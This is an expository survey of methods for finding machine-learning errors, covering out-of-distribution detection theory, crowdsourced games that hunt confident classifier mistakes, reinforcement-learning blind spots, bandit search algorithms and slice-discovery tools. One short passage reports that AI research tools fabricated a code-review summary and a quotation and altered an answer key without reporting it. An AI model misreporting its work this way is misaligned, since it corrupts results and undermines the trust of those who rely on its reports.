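The guarantee also does not cover high-confidence errors. A white dog belongs to a training category, so it counts as nominal even if the training photographs include no white dogs. Rejecting it would count as a false alarm, even though that would stop the classifier from calling it a cat. A detector could therefore meet the guarantee and still let the classifier mislabel every white dog.

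### Learning from nominal examples alone

Most alien detectors have no mixture sample to learn from. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues studied what can be learned without one. They define a situation as a nominal distribution, an alien distribution and an unknown share of aliens. Detection is *learnable* for a collection of situations if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as its nominal sample grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the collection.

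For the collection of all possible situations, they proved that detection is not learnable. The reason is that aliens and nominal inputs can overlap:

1. Suppose a listed mayfly and an unlisted one look the same as larvae, so that 10% of nominal photographs and 10% of alien photographs are indistinguishable.
2. A detector that accepts these photographs misses 10% of the aliens. One that rejects them raises false alarms for 10% of the nominal insects.
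3. If 1% of the catch is alien, accepting them is better, with an overall error of 0.1% against 9.9%. If 90% is alien, rejecting them is better, with an error of 1% against 9%.
4. The training sample contains only nominal insects, so it is the same in both cases and cannot show which one applies.
5. Whatever the learner does with these photographs, its error will be well above the best possible in at least one of the two cases, and more training data will not help.

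The argument depends on the learner not knowing the share of aliens. If the entomologists knew this share was 1%, they could accept the ambiguous larvae and do as well as anyone could.

Detection can be unlearnable even when nominal inputs and aliens do not overlap. In ordinary PAC learning, a family of rules is learnable exactly when its *VC dimension* is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way, so it measures the family's flexibility. Fang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a family with a finite VC dimension cannot learn detection for all situations without overlap. Nominal inputs could occupy a region of any shape, with aliens in the gaps, and a family of limited flexibility does not have a rule to fit every such region. When no rule fits, the best compromise between missed aliens and false alarms depends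 on how common aliens are, which the learner does not know.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. It is learnable if there are finitely many possible inputs, the detector can represent almost any rule, and nominal and alien inputs do not overlap. The learner can then accept only the inputs it has seen. It never accepts an alien, and its false-alarm rate is the missing mass of its training sample, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Digital photographs technically meet the first condition, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take 256³⁰⁷² different values, so a camera will practically never produce the same one twice. A more useful condition applies when there are finitely many possible nominal distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each nominal distribution, a single detector is nearly the best against every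 alien distribution that might accompany it. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere, but that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from the training images in both subject and style.

### Guarantees without a fixed sample size

These results seem at odds with the fact that many detectors work reasonably well. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) suggests that the definition of learnable is part of the explanation. *Uniform* learnability requires a sample size N(ε, δ), fixed in advance, that is large enough for every situation in the collection. *Non-uniform* learnability requires only that the learner eventually stops and, with probability at least 1 − δ, has an error within ε of the best possible. How long this takes may depend on the situation, with no upper limit.

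A learner can guarantee that it detects inputs from new categories (aliens) if it knows a minimum distance between them and inputs from known categories (nominal inputs). Suppose inputs are points on a line, and the learner knows that every alien is more than 1 unit from anywhere nominal inputs occur. If it accepts only inputs within 1 unit of a nominal training example, it will never accept an alien. Its only errors will be false alarms on nominal inputs that are more than 1 unit from every training example.

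If the nominal region is at most 100 units long, about 100 intervals of length 1 cover it, and the detector accepts a whole interval once it has seen one example there. After 10,000 examples, the average false-alarm rate is below 0.4% for any nominal distribution, so detection is uniformly learnable. But if nominal inputs are spread evenly over a million units, 10,000 examples cover at most 2% of the region, and the detector rejects the rest. No sample size fixed in advance is large enough for every region. Detection is still non-uniformly learnable, because the learner can test itself on fresh nominal inputs and collect more examples until false alarms are rare.

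Garov and Chaudhuri worked out both answers for several assumptions:

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens and nominal inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| Aliens stay more than a known distance away | Yes | Yes, if the nominal region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the probability density of aliens or of nominal inputs changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes | Yes, if the nominal region has a known maximum size |
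| No overlap, and nominal inputs have a density on a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Yes | No, even with a known maximum size |

The positive answers have practical limits. A non-uniform guarantee doesn't let an engineer work out in advance how much data is needed, and even a uniform one can require impractical amounts. Ten unit intervals cover a line 10 units long, but a ten-dimensional region of that width contains ten billion unit cubes, and raw images have thousands of dimensions. Practical detectors often measure distance between a neural network's internal representations of images instead. These have fewer dimensions, but the theorem then requires aliens to be far away in that representation. An elephant with wings may be close to ordinary elephants if the representation doesn't capture the wings.

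The result in the first row of the table disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough for uniform learning whenever a perfect detector exists. In Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, nominal inputs are spread between 0 and 1, and all the aliens are at a single point that the nominal inputs avoid. The perfect detector accepts everything except that point, and the family of such detectors has a VC dimension of 1. But no finite sample of nominal inputs shows where the point is. A learner that accepts unsampled points will almost certainly accept the aliens, and one that rejects unsampled points will reject nearly every nominal input. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that when a fifth of inputs are aliens, no learning rule can keep its expected error below 16% in every situation without overlap, compared with an error of 20% from accepting everything.

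Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, found exactly which families of rules avoid this trap when the learner must choose its rule from the family. They study learning from positive examples only, which is the same problem if "positive" means nominal. Some inputs are safe to accept because every rule that fits the sample accepts them. For the remaining inputs, the family needs *uniform exterior separability*. This means that for any tolerance η, there is a list of rules that fit the sample such that at most a fraction η of the list accepts any one remaining input. The length of the list may depend on η but not on the sample. A family is uniformly learnable exactly when it has this property and a finite VC dimension.

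The single-point family lacks the property because each of its rules accepts all but one input, so almost every rule on any varied list accepts the aliens. A family has the property if, for example, each of its rules accepts the 54 listed taxa and exactly one other species from an endless catalogue. If the learner picks at random from 20 such rules, each with a different extra species, any unlisted species has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. A learner that always picked the same rule would do badly on a stream full of that rule's extra species. Ben-David and colleagues proved that some families require random choice. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) adds that the standard axioms of set theory do not always settle whether a learner can do without it. This can happen only with infinite families, so it matters little for detectors that run on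 real computers.

In practice, it matters where the assumptions come from. Engineers have to know the distance in the second row of the table before any alien appears, just as Liu and colleagues' method needs a limit on α that its two samples cannot provide. They can roughly estimate the distance by leaving some known categories out of the training data and measuring how far away they fall. But somebody had already thought of those categories, and the next alien may be closer.

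## Experiments in which people search for confident errors

An alarm for new categories does not catch confident mistakes about familiar ones, such as the white dog. To find those, somebody has to compare a program's labels with true ones, and random checks turn up very few when the cases that matter are rare. Attenberg and colleagues worked out how few for the firm that scores web pages for hate speech. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier is right 95% of the time on hateful and harmless pages alike. The share of all pages that are hateful and slip through is

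0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000. An inspector checking pages at random would go through about 20,000 of them to find one, and would meet about 1,000 wrongly flagged harmless pages on the way. Checking only the pages that the classifier passed as harmless barely helps. It passes about 95% of everything, so the inspector would still need about 19,000.

*Active learning*, the standard practice of checking the least certain cases, finds more errors per page. If the classifier is calibrated, half of its labels at a confidence of 0.5 are wrong, compared with one in 100 at 0.99. To find as many errors as possible, an inspector should therefore check only the pages near 0.5, but will then never see a confident error.

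Checking the answers a model is least confident in works little better with some current language models. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 questions containing invented, redefined or ordinary words, with no definitions given. In randomly picked pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the model's stated confidence was lower for the wrong one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For common words with a new meaning, the figure was 46%.

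### Paying people to beat a classifier

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to look for the errors, in a game called Beat the Machine. It took them several attempts to get the rules right. In the first version, Mechanical Turk workers submitted the URLs of pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five URLs, plus up to 50 cents for each page that trusted judges found the classifier had mislabelled. The judges took from a few minutes to a few hours, so the players couldn't tell whether they were playing well.

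The second version showed players the classifier's decision immediately. Players quickly targeted the easiest mistakes, which were harmless pages flagged as hateful, although the firm cared much more about hateful pages that the classifier missed. Some players cheated by submitting random pages and claiming every time that the classifier was wrong.

The researchers then split the game into two tasks, one for each direction of error. In the task for missed hate speech, software could reject any page that the classifier had clearly flagged, without waiting for a judge. They also tied the pay to the classifier's confidence. People earned the full 50 cents for finding a page that the classifier got wrong at close to 100% confidence, and proportionally less for one it got wrong at 75%. They also earned a small bonus for a page that it got right with only 60% confidence.

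They tried this final version on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, and compared it with the usual quality check, *stratified sampling*, which divides the range of scores into equal bins and draws the same number of pages from each. Stratified sampling finds more errors than random sampling because it includes more uncertain cases. For adult content, 16% of the pages in the stratified sample were errors, compared with more than 25% of the players' submissions. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%.

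These percentages do not measure the same effort, because an inspector has to judge whatever page comes next, whereas a player could see the classifier's output and discard any number of pages before submitting one. The 27% leaves out the discarded pages. The difference in severity is more convincing. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had labeled the page harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors from the stratified sample were near misses with middling scores.

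Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the players had found isolated oddities or patterns. They trained a new model only on the players' errors to distinguish wrongly passed pages from wrongly flagged ones. They then tested it on errors they had held back. It did well, and better than a model built the same way from the stratified sample. They concluded that the classifier was failing systematically in whole areas.

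Another possible explanation is that the new model just learned to reverse the old one. Every page in the players' set was an error, so its true label was always the opposite of the old classifier's, and reversing the labels would work even if the errors had nothing else in common. But a reversed classifier should also do well on the errors from the stratified sample, and the model trained on the players' errors did poorly on those. This suggests that the players had found something more specific, although near misses are hard for any model. Attenberg and colleagues published a journal version in 2015, and researchers later ran several experiments to try to improve on the game.

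### Giving the searchers a rule to contradict

Players of Beat the Machine had to guess what the classifier relied on. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) gives workers hints in the form of short rules, which software fits to approximate the classifier's confident predictions. For film reviews, one rule might be that a review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. A worker sees a review that meets this condition and reports an error if the review is actually negative. If it is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it as a negative review that still meets the condition, such as "the best part was leaving", and rejects the task if they can't.

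The classifier in these experiments used only the words in a text, not their order. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" are identical to such a classifier, so training could not teach it to tell them apart. When a worker's contradiction depends on word order, it therefore exposes an unmodelled situation, and also a high-confidence error if the classifier is confident. Workers can find these cases because they read the words in order.

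Vandenhof and Law used film reviews, food reviews and text messages that might be spam. They grouped the training examples by similarity and removed one group to make sure there were enough errors to find. Each error found scored one point, minus a fixed deduction for whatever the worker had done. Compared with Lakkaraju and colleagues' search algorithm, which can only pick from existing examples, the workers' total scores were 67.5% higher for films, 32.1% higher for food and 68.5% higher for text messages.

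The rules helped a great deal with food reviews and text messages but not with films, where they described the classifier poorly, with a precision of only about 61%. The large gain on films therefore probably came simply from letting people write new text. Using an algorithm to choose the most promising rule, rather than picking one at random, also made little difference. The rewritten texts prove that the classifier can fail, but nobody knows how often a real reviewer would write anything like them.

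### Searching through photographs

In 2021, Google ran a public contest called CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning), in which people searched an existing collection of about nine million images. Aroyo and Paritosh explain in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) that they wanted unaltered photographs because other researchers were already fooling classifiers by adding noise that people cannot see. Entrants submitted a photograph with a label and scored if human raters disagreed with the average prediction of several models. An entrant could score twice with a photograph of bagels, once if the models failed to recognize the bagels and once if they labeled them as doughnuts.

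Ten people entered and submitted 10,668 different pairs of photograph and label. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) analysed these pairs using up to 33 paid raters for each pair and six of Google's image classifiers. For 6,564 pairs, at least 66% of the raters agreed on whether the label was right. At least one classifier got 72.8% of these wrong, and all six got 10.8% wrong. The most common reason all six were wrong was that the object looked like something else, as when they mistook a bat for a bird.

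These figures overstate the number of unknown unknowns in one respect, because Parrish and colleagues counted every wrong label, including those given with low confidence. The six classifiers were also variants of one design, so they were more likely to mislabel the same photographs.

The remaining 38.5% of pairs had no agreed answer. For example, raters could not settle whether "bird" applies to a painting of a bird or a whole roast chicken. The results also depended on how the question was worded. One group of raters judged whether the label fitted the photograph, and another saw a classifier's answer and judged whether it was correct. Of the pairs that both groups judged, 36% changed category, usually into or out of "ambiguous". Lakkaraju and colleagues' definition of a high-confidence error requires an oracle with a true label for every input, but a good part of what the entrants found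 had no such label.

In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) found errors without asking anyone to look for them. They trained a classifier on photographs of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on photographs of those plus airplanes, giraffes and clocks. It labelled one airplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999. For each test photograph, they ranked the other photographs by similarity twice, once using the classifier's features and once using the nouns in captions that five people had written. An airplane might be close to birds in the first ranking but close to other airplanes in the second. In each round, they took the 100 photographs on which the two rankings disagreed most, labelled them from the captions, and retrained the classifier with them.

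The classifier started at 46% accuracy because half the test photographs belonged to categories it did not have. It was more confident, on average, when it mislabelled a photograph from one of these unmodelled categories (0.785) than when it confused two familiar categories (0.678), though the experiment covered only three hidden ones.

When the researchers added only photographs from the missing categories, which requires knowing what is missing, accuracy reached 83% by the fifth round. It took until the tenth round to reach 82% when they added whichever photographs the method picked. The classifier's confidence in its remaining wrong labels fell to about the level of ordinary mistakes, so even where it was still wrong, many of its errors had become known unknowns.

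### Situations that an agent cannot tell apart

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that learn sequences of actions by trial and error in a simulator, then act in a world containing something the simulator left out. In one example, a car trains in a simulator with no ambulances. On a real road, it cannot distinguish an ambulance from any other large white vehicle, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator would not help, because the car has no feature that separates the two situations.

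They call a simulator state a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to the agent. "Large white vehicle approaching" is a blind spot even if the vehicle is nearly always a van. Retraining the car to pull over for every van would be a poor solution, so the researchers tried to predict where the agent should ask for help.

An oracle can provide the evidence in two ways. With *corrections*, the agent acts and the oracle interrupts any unacceptable action. One interruption proves that a state is a blind spot, but a lack of interruptions is much weaker evidence that it isn't. If one in 100 large white vehicles is an ambulance, the car has a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of meeting 50 large white vehicles without needing a correction. With *demonstrations*, the oracle acts and the agent records where it would have acted differently.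 This also produces false alarms, because two different actions can both be acceptable. For example, the oracle might change lanes where the car would have slowed down.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues combined these unreliable labels using a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating how trustworthy the labels are and estimating which states are blind spots. A classifier then predicts blind spots among states the agent has not visited. This works only if blind spots correlate with features the agent can observe, as being an ambulance correlates with a vehicle's size and colour.

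They tested the method on two simple video games, with a computer program as the oracle. In one, a version of FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes. The target world has copper pipes, near which the bird must fly low, and steel pipes, near which it should fly high, but the agent cannot observe the metal. With an oracle that objected only to the more serious mistakes, the results were:

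| When the agent asks for help | Reward | Share of steps on which it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| Where demonstrations point to a blind spot | −186 | 23% |
| The same, after the oracle has reviewed each disagreement | −373 | 5% |
| Where corrections point to a blind spot | −125 | 14% |
| Always | 13 | 100% |

With corrections, the agent closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking on about one step in seven. It did worse with reviewed demonstrations than with no help. A skilled demonstrator flies low near copper pipes from the start, so the agent gets no labels for the dangerous states it will reach by flying high. Without the review, false alarms happened to make the agent cautious in the early states. The review correctly removed those alarms, and the agent then flew up into danger without asking.

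Demonstrators who make mistakes can be more useful than perfect ones. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, found that imperfect demonstrations helped separate safe states from blind spots because they covered more varied situations. They also proposed adding a few corrections to a set of demonstrations.

The researchers removed the feature, so these blind spots are unmodelled situations by design. The oracle could expose them because it could observe which metal the pipes were made of, whereas an oracle missing the same feature would have found nothing to correct.

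### Language models as searchers

Hiring people is slow and expensive, and a language model can now do some of the same work. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, compared 168 people with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The people and GPT-3.5 Turbo received examples of confident errors by two smaller models, BERT and a version of Llama 2. They were asked to suggest why each error had happened, guess at a different, undiscovered weakness, and write training examples to address both. Many of the errors occurred on test texts in which software had changed words or letters without changing the meaning.

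Retraining on the language model's examples reduced the smaller models' confident errors by 23% on average, and retraining on people's examples reduced them by 22%. Retraining on known errors with corrected labels reduced confident errors by only 9% for BERT and 7% for Llama 2, so trying to explain the errors seems to have helped. Using people cost $1,072, and using the language model cost $46.

Results varied widely between tasks. When BERT had to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, examples from people cut its confident errors by 35%, while examples from the language model cut them by only 8%. One participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference, which the language model missed. On the less familiar task of judging what one text implies about another, several participants misunderstood what they had to do, and in one test their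 examples increased BERT's confident errors by 5%. All the models in this comparison are far weaker than current ones, so the gap between people and language models may be quite different today.

Newer models can still introduce confident errors while helping to look for them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested how well six frontier models could judge a writer's age, lists mistakes made by the AI tools used in the research. The tools made up a summary of a code review, invented a quotation as evidence and altered an answer key without reporting it. Manual checks caught all of these before publication. The altered key is the most worrying, because answers are graded against it, and a wrong key can hide real errors or create false ones.

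### How common the errors are, and which ones nobody looks for

None of these searches measures how often confident errors occur in use. If players find 100 hateful pages that a classifier confidently labeled acceptable, the web may contain 200 such pages or 200,000. The Good-Turing estimate does not apply here, because it requires independent draws and the players choose where to look. The 100 pages also do not prove that the classifier is overconfident, since even a calibrated classifier makes some confident errors.

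A search can greatly reduce the number of checks needed to measure an error rate, though. Attenberg and colleagues mention hatred of dwarves as a real but very rare kind of hate speech. If players discover that the classifier misses it, the firm could gather pages that mention dwarves and check a random sample. If one in 50 is hateful and missed, the firm can expect to find one such page per 50 checks instead of one per 20,000. The resulting error rate applies only to that one topic, which somebody has already thought of.

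The examples people come up with depend partly on what is easy to find. CATS4ML entrants could choose among 23 labels, and 26% of their pairs were for "bird", while "nurse" had only 45 pairs out of more than 10,000. Parrish and colleagues suggest that entrants chose birds partly because the collection has many bird images that are easy to browse. The low number for "nurse" doesn't show that the classifiers recognize nurses well.

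People's sense of what is unusual can also mislead them about a model. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Perspective*, point out that an image that looks odd to a person may not be rare in the model's training data. Their annotation tool therefore shows typical and similar images from a dataset beside the one under review, and they used it to collect judgments on 10,000 images. The opposite mistake, assuming that an ordinary-looking image is common in the training data, is harder to prevent. A white dog looks ordinary, so a searcher who has not seen the training photographs has little reason to try one.

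In a 2019 follow-up, *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied how to use knowledge of both a person's and an agent's blind spots to decide which of them should take control. This can help when one of them recognizes a danger that the other misses, but not when both miss it.

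## Experiments in which an algorithm chooses which predictions to check

People who search for a model's confident errors mostly find the kinds they think of. An algorithm can instead choose which predictions a person should check, and use each answer to decide what to check next. Lakkaraju and colleagues built the first such algorithm for finding confident errors. Two later papers reused versions of the same test data, and each argued that earlier searches had the wrong target.

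Lakkaraju and colleagues assumed a searcher who did not build the model and has never seen its training data. The searcher has unlabelled examples, the model's label and confidence for each, and an oracle who can supply a limited number of true labels. The *critical class* is the label that does the most damage when it is wrong, such as "harmless" on a page of hate speech. The search covers only examples that the model gave this label with a confidence above 0.65, and in the experiments the oracle could check a fifth of them. Each error found earned one point, and each check deducted up to 0.2 points for the oracle's time.

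### Groups of predictions as slot machines

The algorithm first sorts the examples into groups. If two photographs have similar features and the model labels both as cats with similar confidence, it probably did so for the same reason, so an error on one makes an error on the other more likely. A good group therefore contains examples with similar features and confidence. It also differs from the other groups and has a short description. Finding the best set of groups would take far too long, so the algorithm adds one group at a time, favouring those that cover many ungrouped examples and score well on these criteria.

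It then treats the choice of which group to check as a *multi-armed bandit* problem. In this problem, a gambler does not know how often each slot machine pays out, and has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. Here each group is a machine, each check is a play, and each error is a payout.

Suppose a model that learned from black dogs and pale cats has labelled 100 photographs "cat". Group A contains 10 small white animals, six of them chihuahuas. Group B contains 50 white cats, and group C contains 40 brown dogs. The algorithm begins with one check in each group, and the oracle reports a dog from A, a cat from B and a dog from C. The error rates so far are 1, 0 and 1. To each rate the algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty, which at this stage is

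√(2 ln T / n)

where T is the total number of checks and n is the number in that group. After three checks the bonus is 1.48 for every group, so A and C score 2.48 and B scores 1.48. The next check goes to A or C. But B's bonus grows while the algorithm neglects it. If A and C keep producing dogs, B overtakes them after about ten checks, and the algorithm looks at a second white cat in case the first was unrepresentative.

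Ordinary bandit methods assume that a slot machine's odds stay the same, but a group runs out of errors as the oracle finds them. Suppose the first eight checks in A turn up all six chihuahuas and then two cats. The plain error rate is 0.75, although the two photographs left are both cats. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore weighted each result by the number of photographs left in the group now, divided by the number left just after that result. The first chihuahua gets a weight of 2/9 and the latest cat a weight of 1, and the weighted error rate is 0.54. This is still too high, but the weighted rate falls faster than the plain one.

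They tried the algorithm on four collections:

- 10,000 sentences from film reviews, which the model sorted into positive and negative
- 10,000 sentences about films, which it sorted into objective and subjective
- 50,000 Amazon reviews, where the model learned from reviews of electronics and then judged reviews of books
- 25,000 photographs of dogs and cats, with only black dogs and no black cats in the training half

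*Entropy* measures how evenly the errors are spread across the groups. It is 3 bits if eight groups share the errors equally, 1 bit if two groups do, and 0 if one group has them all. The entropy was about 32–37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes.

The experiments measured the choice of checks by *regret*, the difference between the algorithm's score and that of a player who always picks the group with the highest expected reward. The new bandit had the lowest regret on three collections. On the Amazon reviews, an older method with a fixed discount had slightly lower regret, but its performance depended on choosing the right discount beforehand. The complete algorithm also beat random checking, checking the least confident predictions, and checking the examples least like the training data, although this last method had the advantage of access to the training data.

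This approach assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can identify the clusters. Suppose 1,000 examples include 100 errors. If all 100 are in one group of 200, half the checks in that group find an error, and the algorithm soon concentrates on it. If every group has an error rate of 10%, the choice of group makes no difference, and the algorithm does no better than blind search. It also does no better if the errors cluster but the features don't capture what they have in common.

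In three of the four datasets, the researchers had removed whole subgroups from the training data, which almost guaranteed that errors would cluster. The Amazon reviews are better evidence for the first assumption, that errors cluster, because those errors came from an ordinary change in what the reviews were about.

The second assumption concerns the searcher's features, which can be richer than the model's. For instance, if a classifier ignores word order, a search program that records it could group texts by word order and find where the classifier fails. In principle, this kind of search can expose some unmodelled situations as well as mistakes about familiar ones, provided somebody gives the searcher the feature that the model lacks.

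### Less credit for finding the same mistake again

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that the bandit earns a full point for every error, even one almost identical to the last. Once it finds a group with many errors, it therefore has no incentive to search elsewhere until those errors run out. Most of the first five errors that an optimal bandit policy found among the cat and dog images were similar-looking tabby cats near a cage. The first five found by Bansal and Weld's own method were much more varied.

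They proposed a score for how well the errors found so far represent everything the searcher might want to know about:

U = Σₓ c(x) · max sim(x, q)

The sum covers every example x in the search. The term c(x) is the model's confidence in its label for x, and sim(x, q) is the similarity between x and an error q. Similarity is 1 for identical examples and close to 0 for very different ones. The maximum is over all errors found so far, so only the error most similar to x counts.

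For example, a model might label five photographs of dogs as "cat", each with confidence 0.9. Three show chihuahuas, which have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and two show brown dogs, which have a similarity of 0.8. The similarity between a chihuahua and a brown dog is 0. Finding one chihuahua scores 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 2.52. A second chihuahua then adds only 0.09, while a brown dog adds 0.9 × (1 + 0.8) = 1.62. Under the original scoring, either would have added a full point. The new scoring also gives more credit for errors that resemble many other examples than for isolated ones.

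Choosing the best set of errors is intractable even for a searcher who knows where they all are. But finding one error never increases the gain from another, so greedy search, which always takes the largest available gain, is a good approximation. If the searcher knows all the errors, a standard theorem guarantees that greedy search will reach at least 63% of the best possible score.

A real searcher does not know where the errors are, so the guarantee no longer applies. Bansal and Weld's algorithm multiplies each possible gain by an estimated probability that the example is an error. The estimate starts from the model's confidence and moves towards the error rate the oracle has found in the example's group. On average, the algorithm scored 60.9% as much as a greedy searcher who knows all the errors, ranging from 48% for the photographs to 74% for the Amazon reviews. It scored between 24%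 and 46% more than the bandit.

The lead over the bandit is not very surprising, since the bandit was not designed for this score. Bansal and Weld also did not compare against the exact 2017 method. They had to rebuild the data sets, which the earlier team had not released, and they formed groups in a simpler way.

### Errors that a calibrated model ought to make

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, objected that the mistakes both methods find may be no more than the model's confidence implies. If a calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions at 90% confidence, about 100 will be wrong, and a searcher who found all 100 would have learned only that the model's confidence was accurate. If 250 were wrong, the model's accuracy would be 75%. It would be overconfident by 15 percentage points, and anyone who relied on its stated confidence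 would have prepared for too few mistakes. The objection is stronger near the threshold of 0.65, where a calibrated model gets about 35% of its predictions wrong.

They also found that a much simpler method, checking the least confident predictions, beat the coverage method on its own coverage score in all four data sets. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 examples from each data set and allowed 100 checks per sample.

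The formula helps to explain this, because c(x) is the confidence of the examples near an error, and the error's own confidence hardly matters. An error at confidence 0.66 can therefore score almost as much as one at 0.99 if both are near the same confident predictions. Since errors are more common at low confidence, the easiest way to get a high score is to find many low-confidence errors.

This contradicts Bansal and Weld, who reported that their method beat the same simple rule on all four data sets. Maurer and Bennette used the published data from that paper and do not explain the discrepancy, though their smaller samples may have contributed to it. Because the ranking can reverse like this, the score is weak evidence that one method is better than another at finding confident errors.

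Their alternative borrows from the problem of deciding where to build warehouses so that no customer is too far from one:

W = Σ ln(1/(1 − c(q))) − D

The sum covers the errors found so far, and D is the average distance from each example to the nearest found error, which encourages the search to spread out. The logarithm gives a larger reward for an error made with higher confidence. If a model is calibrated, finding an error at confidence c takes 1/(1 − c) checks on average, or 10 checks at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. The rewards are the logarithms of these numbers, 2.3 and 4.6. Without the logarithm, the search might use all its checks on extremely rare errors.

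The search aims for the highest expected gain, so what matters is the reward multiplied by the chance of an error. Leaving distance aside, a few cases show where the formula would send it:

| Confidence | Actual error rate | Expected reward per check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 35% (calibrated) | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 10% (calibrated) | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 25% (overconfident) | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 1% (calibrated) | 0.05 |
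| 0.99 | 5% (overconfident) | 0.23 |

The formula only partly addresses the objection that led to it. The search correctly puts the overconfident predictions at 0.90 first, but it would choose calibrated predictions at 0.65 over predictions at 0.99 that are wrong five times as often as their confidence implies.

Maurer and Bennette compare methods using the *standardized discovery ratio*, which is the number of errors found divided by the number that the model's confidence predicts for the same checks. If 1,000 predictions at 90% confidence are checked, the expected number of errors is 100, so finding 250 gives a ratio of 2.5. For a calibrated model, the ratio is about 1.

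On the photographs, the new method's median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage method and 1.6 times that of both the bandit and the least-confident rule. The new method also typically did best on the Amazon reviews. On the two collections of sentences about films, where the models were most overconfident just above the 0.65 threshold, all four methods did about equally well.

### Errors, overconfidence or blind spots

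A perfectly calibrated model can still have a serious defect, such as getting every white dog wrong. The calibration objection holds for errors scattered at random, but errors that form a pattern are informative even when the model makes no more errors than expected.

The blind spot is therefore the most useful target for a search. Scoring a search by the number of errors it finds gives credit for mistakes that everybody expected. Overall overconfidence is a real defect, but a random sample is enough to find it. If 25 of 100 randomly chosen predictions at 90% confidence are wrong, the model is almost certainly overconfident, and its users can lower the stated confidence to match. But a random sample may contain too few white dogs for anyone to notice the pattern, and lowering the confidence of every prediction would not fix it. A user who knows about the pattern can send photographs of white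 animals to a person.

Bansal and Weld's insistence on variety still applies under this target, and so does Maurer and Bennette's comparison with the expected error rate, if it is made group by group. But group-by-group comparison can mislead, because anyone can assemble a group with a 100% error rate by collecting errors after the fact. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A search tool that returned only the other 10% would make it seem that the classifier always fails on such photographs. To establish a blind spot, the searcher has to describe the group without mentioning the errors and then check a fresh sample from it.

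### Tools that look for patterns in known errors

Since about 2019, most work on this problem has been called *slice discovery*. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a coherent group of examples on which the model's average loss exceeds its population average by more than a set amount. This definition has no confidence threshold, so a slice can contain low-confidence mistakes as well as high-confidence ones. Most of these tools also start with true labels for all the data and look for what the errors have in common, whereas the 2017 bandit had to find the errors first.

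When the data are in a table, a program can search through combinations of columns. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) gives SliceFinder and SliceLine as examples. Photographs have no columns, so most tools for images use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then look for clusters with many errors.

Plumb and colleagues tested four such tools on models in which they had created blind spots by mislabelling certain training images. They counted a blind spot as discovered if the groups of images that were mostly inside it together covered at least 80% of it for artificial pictures of simple shapes, or at least 50% for real photographs, where the task is harder.

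| Tool | Blind spots discovered, simple shapes | Blind spots discovered, real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Even PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues designed, missed about half the blind spots in real photographs under the more lenient standard. The tools did worse when a model had several blind spots, often because they merged two or more into one group. On the photographs, they also did worse when the blind spot was narrower, such as elephants with people rather than all zebras. Missing a blind spot can be harmful, since other researchers have found that repairing a single one often makes a model worse on others.

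A person then has to describe each group. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to do this for a model that detects objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 images, some from Domino, some from PlaneSpot and some made up of random errors, and wrote down where the model seemed to fail. The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description. They called a description correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on all images of the same object.

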